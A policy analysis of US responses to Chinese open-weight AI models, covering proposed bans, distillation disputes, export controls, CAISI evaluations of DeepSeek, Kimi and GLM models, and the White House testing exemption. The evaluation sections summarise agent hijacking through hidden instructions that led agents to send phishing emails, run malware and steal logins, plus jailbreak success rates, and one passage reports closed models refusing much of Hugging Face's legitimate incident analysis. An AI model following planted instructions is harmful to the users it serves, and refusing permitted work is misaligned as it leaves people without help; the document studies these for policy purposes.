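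Bans on government purchases have the strongest security case, because the government can order its own agencies to remove a model and check that they have, and because a backdoor would be especially dangerous on their machines. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which was law by 15 October. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also cover software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

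An advisory is the easiest option to issue and to withdraw. It could be valuable if it described a specific flaw that companies could test for. A general warning about Chinese models would mostly frighten cautious companies, such as banks and government contractors, without changing what others do.

Commerce would presumably base a supply-chain rule on the powers it used to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. That ban cut off Kaspersky's updates, which made the software much less useful, but a language model keeps working without updates. Commerce also chose not to penalise people who kept using Kaspersky, and it would have at least as much trouble finding people who kept a copy of K3.

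### The industry letter

Huang responded to the threats on 24 July by posting an open letter with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But it opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use and that many independent teams can find and fix flaws in open models. It also points out that closed models can be breached or misused.

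The letter's proposed alternative is hard to reconcile with its concession. It calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but once a published model has caused harm, the government cannot withdraw it. The government can only help victims, repair the systems under attack and restrict the next model. Those responses may be enough for fraud or spam, where each incident is small and defenders can learn from it, but they are much less adequate for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

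The letter never mentions China. This made it easier to sign, since an American developer could defend open weights without defending its Chinese competitors. Most of the signatories also had commercial reasons to sign:

- Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running models. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so users of open models could become more important customers, as Forlini (2026) observes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.
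- Microsoft and IBM rent out computing on which customers can run open models.
- Hugging Face distributes models and could become responsible for policing them.
- Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs develop open models.
- Replit, Perplexity, Box and ServiceNow build products on AI models and benefit when these are cheap. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that he would welcome the price pressure from Chinese models.
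- Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Emergence Capital invest in start-ups that make or use models.
- CrowdStrike sells cyber defence, so the argument about defenders applies directly to its business.

Microsoft later posted the letter with more signatories, including OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about officials deciding which models a company may offer. OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

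Reflection's signature is more surprising, because a ban on Chinese models would remove its strongest competitors. It may have feared that restrictions would spread to American open models, or it may simply have agreed with the letter, which it could sign without defending Kimi.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he opposed banning open models, which he called protectionist and ineffective. He preferred tighter chip controls, action against distillation and stronger safety tests for all models. He also disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Anthropic has an interest too, because free models put pressure on its prices. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors,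 and one of Axios' sources claimed that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

### Brookings's case against a ban

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes an economic case against bans, arguing that they weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares the proposal to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, reduced choice, and slowed innovation in the United States but did nothing to stop Chinese cars from taking over markets elsewhere. It also argues that American open models would spread around the world if they were as good as the Chinese ones.

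The comparison works well for foreign markets. A company in Brazil would ignore an American ban on Kimi, and might find Kimi more attractive if American developers improved more slowly without the competition. The comparison works less well inside the United States. Customs officers cannot stop a file the way they can stop a car at a port, so Americans with their own hardware would lose less than American car buyers did. A ban on hosting might also help Reflection win customers, at least for a while.

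Brookings adds that people who want restrictions cite national security threats with little or no evidence. This is too dismissive, because the British and American tests of K3's safeguards, published less than three weeks earlier, are evidence of danger from capable open models, though not of a danger unique to Chinese ones.

Both Brookings and Uren use the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what Americans would lose. Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. It then used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This is a strong argument for having a capable open model available, but the model doesn't have to be Chinese. There were few alternatives in July, but by December American companies had published several models that could probably do similar work, so the example is now a weaker argument against restricting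 Chinese ones.

### The dispute over distillation

The accusation against Moonshot followed months of complaints. In an April memo, Kratsios had accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Shortly before K3 came out, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were rapidly catching up through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

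Distillation probably explains only part of K3's performance. Officials said that Moonshot had copied Fable, but Fable was publicly available for less than three weeks before K3's launch, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 to 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but it must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier. It could have copied older American models over a longer period. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance, although his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the importance of distillation.

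Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts most of this but still wants the government to act. He notes that every AI laboratory uses distillation, often on its own models. A general ban, he argues, would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn the answers it receives into training data. It would also protect two or three leading companies at everyone else's expense. He objects instead to covert extraction on an industrial scale, which he regards as fraud. He thinks the United States should be prepared to sanction laboratories that do this and already has the legal powers to do so. He expects this to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, since Chinese laboratories also do serious research of their own.

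This is close to the position in the industry letter, which describes distillation as a legitimate technique and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful extraction. The two positions could still differ on the remedy. A company that sues has to prove its case in court, whereas the government can impose sanctions based on secret evidence. Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Publishing that evidence would make sanctions easier to defend, although it might also help laboratories hide their copying.

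Treasury sanctions could go further than the Entity List by forbidding Americans to pay a laboratory or do other business with it. They would probably be less effective against free downloads, because the main law behind such sanctions exempts "informational materials" and courts have not settled whether model weights qualify.

Companies can also defend themselves without waiting for the government. Zhou describes the measures that Anthropic announced in October:

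- Users can no longer edit the conversation history in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning.
- Older models cannot reach the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage system looks for bulk extraction and wrongly flags less than 0.1% of traffic.
- Suspicious accounts face lower limits, charges for some malicious requests, and bans.

Anthropic said these measures reduced the amount of reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also gave up some revenue and inconvenienced some legitimate users. It wants its competitors to adopt similar defences, because otherwise copying will move to the service with the weakest protection.

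There is some evidence from China that defences against distillation work. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites people familiar with Z.ai who said that it had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the defences had not stopped Chinese laboratories from making progress.

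### Where controls can work

Two analyses on the legal site Lawfare examine what the government could realistically enforce. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) consider what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend heavily on how far a model has got when the government steps in.

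The best opportunity to restrict a model comes before it exists, because training needs scarce chips. On 16 November Commerce announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. A week later Commerce blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the chip buyer Megaspeed. Officials thought these companies might divert chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listings therefore concern hardware and don't restrict Alibaba's Qwen models.

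The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If Moonshot had been keeping pace with the frontier and each release still brought the same improvement, yearly releases would put it another six months behind every year. That would give defenders much more time to fix vulnerabilities before an equally capable open model appeared. But the chip controls slow harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and they give Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips. Feng reports that systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could already run K3, though running a model is easier than training one. Just Security argues that such controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

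The US government has little power to stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing an open model. A laboratory that uploads its own model from China isn't exporting it from the United States, and American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. The Chinese government could stop the upload, and its draft export controls may give it a convenient way to do so.

After a model is published, the most useful targets for restrictions are the companies that distribute and run it. Tech Policy Press argues that criminals could not easily obtain a banned model, because an American ban could reach Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is a fair point about the largest models, since few criminals have the hardware to run K3. But they could rent machines from a foreign provider, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. A ban on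 hosting would make misuse less convenient for unskilled people in the United States, but it would do much less to hinder foreign intelligence services or organised ransomware groups.

Opponents of controls often point to the American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. According to CEPA, the Clinton administration loosened them in 1996, after it became clear that they left foreign internet users less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they worked. This is a good precedent for attempts to contain published software but a poor one for restricting chips, because a few skilled programmers could write an encryption program on ordinary computers, and nobody can train a frontier model that way.

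### How such rules could bind American models

If a rule against Chinese models covered only the originals, a company could change a few weights, rename the model and sell it as American. Section 1651 therefore covers derivative models, meaning those whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Cursor's coding product, which it built on Kimi, would be an obvious candidate. Including distillation makes the category much wider. For example, Nvidia trained some of its Llama Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Whether these models would count depends on how officials interpret "substantially".

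If an American laboratory trained a model on a million worked examples, 200,000 of them generated by Qwen, it would have to know this, keep records and persuade an agency that a fifth was not substantial. Developers who publish their training data could at least show where it came from. Others might avoid any contact with Chinese models, or stop offering their own models to the government. Hosting companies would also have to check the origins of American uploads to find disguised Chinese models.

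If the government bans K3 because it can help with cyberattacks, it will find it hard to explain why an American company may publish an equally capable model. Tech Policy Press wants the government to outlaw any open model, from any country, that fails a safety assessment. This is more consistent, but it would turn a measure against Chinese competition into a licensing system for American developers. Catasta's objection that a ban would set an "awful precedent" makes more sense given that possibility.

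Export controls would bind American developers first, because they publish from the United States. The June order against Fable and Mythos was the first American export control on an AI model, and it applied to an American company. Lawfare observed that the next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available to users regardless of borders.

American developers could also challenge such rules in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. If weights do count, Americans who download Chinese models might also have a claim, since in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

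## Government testing of Chinese models and the Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A government can test Chinese models and publish the results instead of banning them. CAISI has done this since 2025. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the Commerce Department to do it and to help American open models spread.

The same test can protect users and promote American products. If CAISI finds that attackers can easily trick a Chinese model into sending phishing emails, a bank should know this before installing the model, and may well buy an American one instead. That is a good outcome if the American model is safer. But the result will mislead the bank if CAISI compared the Chinese model with an American one that the bank couldn't use anyway, or never tested the American alternative for the same flaw.

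### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones. These were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Only gpt-oss had open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. The main findings were:

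- Performance: the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. On software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more.
- Cost: one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results across 13 benchmarks.
- Hijacking: an attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
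- Jailbreaking: when testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.
- Censorship: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI hadn't tested any British, French or Korean models, so its results supported at most a claim about DeepSeek.

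The timing also helped the American models. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The former official says the results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them, and there is no sign that they delayed on purpose. By the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5. An early report would have reached companies while they were deciding whether to use R1, but it would probably have shown a smaller American lead.

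### Open models compared with open models

A company that wants to run a model on its own machines can't choose GPT-5. In the autumn of 2025 its best-known new American option was gpt-oss. CAISI printed the scores that such a company would need in December, in CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss (US) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
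| Cybench (cyber) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. American models dominated among closed models, but the Chinese models were mostly ahead among these open ones. The comparison is a little unfair to gpt-oss because its larger version has about 117 billion parameters to V3.1's 671 billion, which makes it much cheaper to run.

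CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many first-month downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Gpt-oss therefore had more than twice as many as R1. This was good news for an administration that wanted American open models to spread, and it is odd that Commerce didn't emphasize it more.

### Later evaluations

CAISI's later work is less flattering to the American side, and more useful for that reason. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. It got there with a method from school testing, called item response theory, which treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

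pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, it would succeed about 93% of the time.

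DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI's eight-month estimate deserves more trust because it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand and included some that DeepSeek couldn't have seen. The estimate comes from the full set, although one of CAISI's charts shows only benchmarks on which V4-Pro lagged.

The cost result had reversed since 2025. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered a fair match, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, V4-Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more. CAISI used the developers' prices, although other companies can host V4-Pro and charge less.

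CAISI published mixed results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. An automated system also designed attacks specifically for GLM-5.2, and these succeeded, though they took more attempts than against other open models and fewer than against American closed ones. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI scored whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

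A week later, CAISI and Britain's AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered only cyber abilities. They found that K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### What comes from China and what comes from open weights

Political censorship is the clearest weakness tied to a model's origin, since Chinese developers train it into their models to satisfy domestic rules. The degree of censorship varies a lot with language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Just Security says that CAISI has found agreement with party talking points increasing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. The Kimi result doesn't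 fit that claim very well, because in Chinese the model was only about as censored as R1-0528, a model several months older.

Censorship could matter even to a company that never asks about politics. Just Security cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned a topic the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the usual rate were 20%, it would rise to as much as 30%. A Tibetan charity using R1 to build a website would have reason to worry, though an attacker would gain little unless they could influence the prompts.

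Using DeepSeek's app risks sending data to China, but running a copy of the model on the user's own server does not, as Just Security acknowledges.

Open weights let users remove a model's safeguards, whatever the developer's nationality. CAISI acknowledges this in the GLM-5.2 report and describes its jailbreaking results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

CAISI tested the safeguards of the American closed models with their filters for harmful requests switched on, while GLM-5.2 was protected only by its training. This matches what users of each would get, so it is a reasonable way to compare a hosted service with a model that someone runs at home. It can't show that American developers make safer models than Chinese ones, because an American developer that published its weights would also lose control of the filters.

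For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American filters so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Without them, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on exploit development, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Each choice makes sense for its own test. But no customer can use the filtered and unfiltered versions at once, and a reader who combines the two sets of results will picture an American product that is better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits and also refuses to write them.

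How easily a model can be hijacked seems to depend mainly on how developers train it. The older R1-0528 constantly followed hidden instructions, while the newer GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack, though both are open Chinese models.

Testing American open models alongside Chinese ones is the obvious way to separate these causes, but CAISI has done less of it over time. It included gpt-oss in both of its 2025 evaluations. However, its summary of the DeepSeek results gives a single jailbreaking figure for all the American reference models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did. All the American models that CAISI names in its three evaluations from May to July 2026 are closed. The United States had few strong open models at the time, which is a good reason to leave them out of a capability comparison but not out of a test of safeguards.

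A better test would run GLM-5.2, gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same servers without filters, first as published and then after testers had trained them not to refuse. If the American models refused more often than GLM-5.2 as published, but not after the retraining, buyers would learn that American developers had tried harder to prevent misuse, but that their efforts made little difference to a determined attacker. CAISI could now add Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo to the test.

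### What the Act would do

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced H.R. 10152 on 27 August 2026. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee passed it five days later. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by his office, summarises the bill's main provisions.

The bill defines qualified open models as those that "U.S. persons" develop and make available. It excludes models from "covered nations" and from entities they control. Other American laws define "covered nations" as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition in the summary contains no safety condition, so an American model that did badly in a government test would still qualify for help. The government would apparently neither promote a French model from Mistral as American nor assess it as an adversary's.

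The definition is less clear about American products, such as Cursor's coding tool, that are built on Chinese models. If retraining Moonshot's Kimi counts as developing a model, Commerce could end up promoting a Moonshot product under an American name. If it doesn't, Commerce will have to trace each model's origin, as the Pentagon would under the Senate's purchasing ban.

Commerce would have to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, work with American companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad. The barriers could include a shortage of computing power, customers' worries about support, or safety rules. A company that has to wait six weeks for a test before it can publish a model might reasonably call the test a barrier, and the officials hearing this complaint would have a duty to address barriers. Evans's office says that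 the bill encourages "commonsense guardrails", but the provisions it describes don't place any on American developers.

Commerce would also have to assess foreign adversaries' models for five groups of risks, most of which are not peculiar to foreign adversaries:

| Risk to assess in adversaries' models | Could an American open model pose it? |
|---|---|
| Exposure of personal and proprietary information | Yes, if the host is careless, though Beijing could not order the developer to hand it over |
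| Supply-chain security | Yes, although a backdoor for a hostile state is less likely |
| Inaccuracy and censorship | Inaccuracy, yes. Communist Party censorship only if the model was built on a Chinese one |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Yes |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or other threats to national security | Yes |

According to Evans's office, Commerce would compare American models with foreign ones only on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The office's account includes no requirement to assess American models for the same risks as foreign ones. A risk that Commerce measures only in foreign models will look like a fault specific to them. For example, if a future report found that a Chinese model gave detailed answers to dangerous biology questions and cost 10% more to run than Amazon's Ergo, readers would naturally conclude that Ergo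 was safer as well as cheaper, even if nobody had asked Ergo the biology questions.

The bill has not moved since September, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, still lists it as before the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Even bills that got further had stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes Evans's bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

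### Promoting and judging in the same department

People who have spent a year persuading foreign companies to adopt an American model will be reluctant to publish evidence that it is dangerous. Without falsifying anything, they can test the Chinese model first, leave an embarrassing benchmark out of the summary, or delay approving a report.

Congress has separated promotion from safety regulation before. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, it removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. Those agencies could license reactors and ground aircraft, so a conflict of interest could lead directly to deaths. CAISI can't stop anyone from releasing a model. If it is biased, it does harm by misleading buyers and lawmakers, or by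 causing foreign governments to distrust its findings even when they are right.

CAISI had this conflict before Evans wrote his bill. The mission the Commerce Department set for it included assessing adversaries' models, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. The administration had renamed the centre by October 2026, but *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards institute that houses it, still lists all of these tasks.

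On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Less than three months earlier, Kratsios had publicly accused Moonshot of copying American models. He may be right, but the accusation makes him a poor choice to oversee an impartial test of Moonshot's next Kimi model.

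The centre is also small and unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor was fired within days of being hired. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. The pause wasn't permanent, since NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of that month. The centre's closer tie to the White House could bring it more attention and money, as some people think, but would also make awkward results easier to hold back.

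Buyers still need the information. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards. Just Security found only one major American cloud provider, Microsoft, that had ever publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated such models. Without CAISI's testing, a hospital choosing a model would have had little information beyond the developer's advertising.

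CAISI's record is also better than Lutnick's remarks would suggest. It reported that DeepSeek had become cheaper than its American rival, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it came out, and that public hijacking attacks didn't work on GLM-5.2. An organisation that cared only about promotion would have left out all three findings. Outsiders can download the same weights and repeat the public benchmarks, though they can't check the private ones, which include the tests of hijacking and misuse. CAISI has therefore been fairly impartial in reporting results but much less so in choosing what to compare, a problem the Act would write into law.

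On 3 September, *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an editorial column in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, accused the bill of "blatant double standards" for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. It advised Washington to collaborate instead of "slapping risk labels" on other countries' products. As evidence that developers preferred open models, it noted that such models had handled 54% of the tokens on one American platform, Vercel's AI Gateway, on 25 August.

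The complaint about double standards is accurate about the risk assessments, but the column doesn't mention or dispute any of CAISI's findings. Its claim that China firmly opposes technology blockades also looks weak, since the Chinese government restricts access to Hugging Face and six weeks later proposed its own controls on AI exports. Still, foreign buyers may find the criticism persuasive, and Congress could answer most of it by requiring Commerce to assess American open models for the same risks.

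Just Security proposes something similar, with one set of standards for jailbreaking, hijacking, backdoors and political alignment that any model could pass, American or foreign, open or closed. It estimates that $60 million a year, six times the centre's present budget, would pay for regular testing. The author also wants to use the results to justify restrictions and to "degrade" Chinese developers, so the proposal isn't neutral about China. He expects no Chinese model to come close to passing. If the standards penalised models whose safeguards users can remove, American open models might not pass either.

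In June the House Science Committee approved another bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte, that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A centre with its own statute would be harder to shut down or rename, but the statute alone wouldn't stop the Commerce Secretary or the White House from controlling what it publishes.

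Shared testing is more promising, because a British institute has no duty to promote American models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing frontier AI will depend on the technical credibility of institutions like AISI, not on competition between countries. If AISI endorses a finding about Kimi, a company in Brazil or India has less reason to dismiss it as American salesmanship. It would have even less reason if the two institutes tested Ergo in the same report.

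## The exemption of open-weight models from White House safety testing

CAISI has mostly tested Chinese models after their release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate process through which American companies could have powerful models tested before release. The White House has not published the resulting rules, but people familiar with them say they exempt open-weight models, the only kind a developer cannot withdraw after release.

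### The order of 2 June

The newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, traces the order to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Trump signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The testing process works like this:

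1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
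5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump ruled out using these provisions to require a licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

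The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but its timetable suits closed ones better. The government's 30 days end when trusted partners get access, and a closed developer can then watch how they use the model before offering it to everyone. An open developer can also start with partners, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. But if it publishes the weights straight away, the 30 days are the only time anyone outside the company can look for problems before release.

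The tests also cover only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon would not meet the definition, whether its weights were open or closed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies other possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

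Closed developers may not feel free to decline the voluntary testing. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. TechTarget notes that it is unclear how voluntary the review will be for companies that sell to federal agencies. An exemption may therefore be quite valuable to the companies that get it.

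### What companies learned on 4 August

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials discussed it with leading AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in *The Wall Street Journal* the same day, cites people familiar with the matter who said the tests would cover only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and that open-weight developers such as Nvidia would be exempt.

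These people expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also thought companies and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns after a release.

Three people familiar with the policy, speaking on condition of anonymity, gave POLITICO a similar account and said the exemption covered both open-source and open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

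No official had confirmed the exemption on the record, and the two newspapers may have shared some sources. Still, their accounts agree, and a White House official who spoke to WIRED a week later also treated open models as outside the framework. The exemption's existence in early August is therefore fairly well supported, but its exact wording is uncertain and could matter a lot. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 as an online service for eleven days before publishing the weights. If an American company did the same, its model might count as closed under the framework until the company published the weights.

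The exemption may have been temporary from the start. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, relayed American reports that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. An official cited by WIRED expected the framework to include open models within months. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, describes this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of what officials had told companies days earlier. 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED report, says the official told WIRED that the government would test open models before release once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

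### The case for the exemption

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption, so the arguments for it come from anonymous officials and the wider debate about open models.

The simplest argument for the exemption is that open models trail the frontier. Dahlkamp and his co-authors noted in August that open models did not yet match the abilities of the top American models, and British testers had just estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. If the government has already tested a stronger closed model, it may learn little from testing a weaker open one.

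But the framework already has a threshold that should exclude weaker models. The exemption therefore makes a difference only for open models capable enough to be covered, and the argument that open models are too weak to need testing doesn't apply to those. The exemption does give developers certainty, which has some value when the tests are classified and the threshold is vague. An exempt developer doesn't have to guess whether officials will consider its next model state of the art.

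The meaning of "state of the art" could also determine which open models are tested if the White House drops the exemption. If the threshold rises whenever closed models improve, an open model that trails by six months might never be covered, even if it could carry out attacks that had alarmed officials half a year earlier. The official who spoke to WIRED seemed to mean a fixed level, that of Mythos and GPT-5.6. A fixed level makes more sense for open models because the damage an attacker can do depends on how well defended the targets are, not on whether a better model exists.

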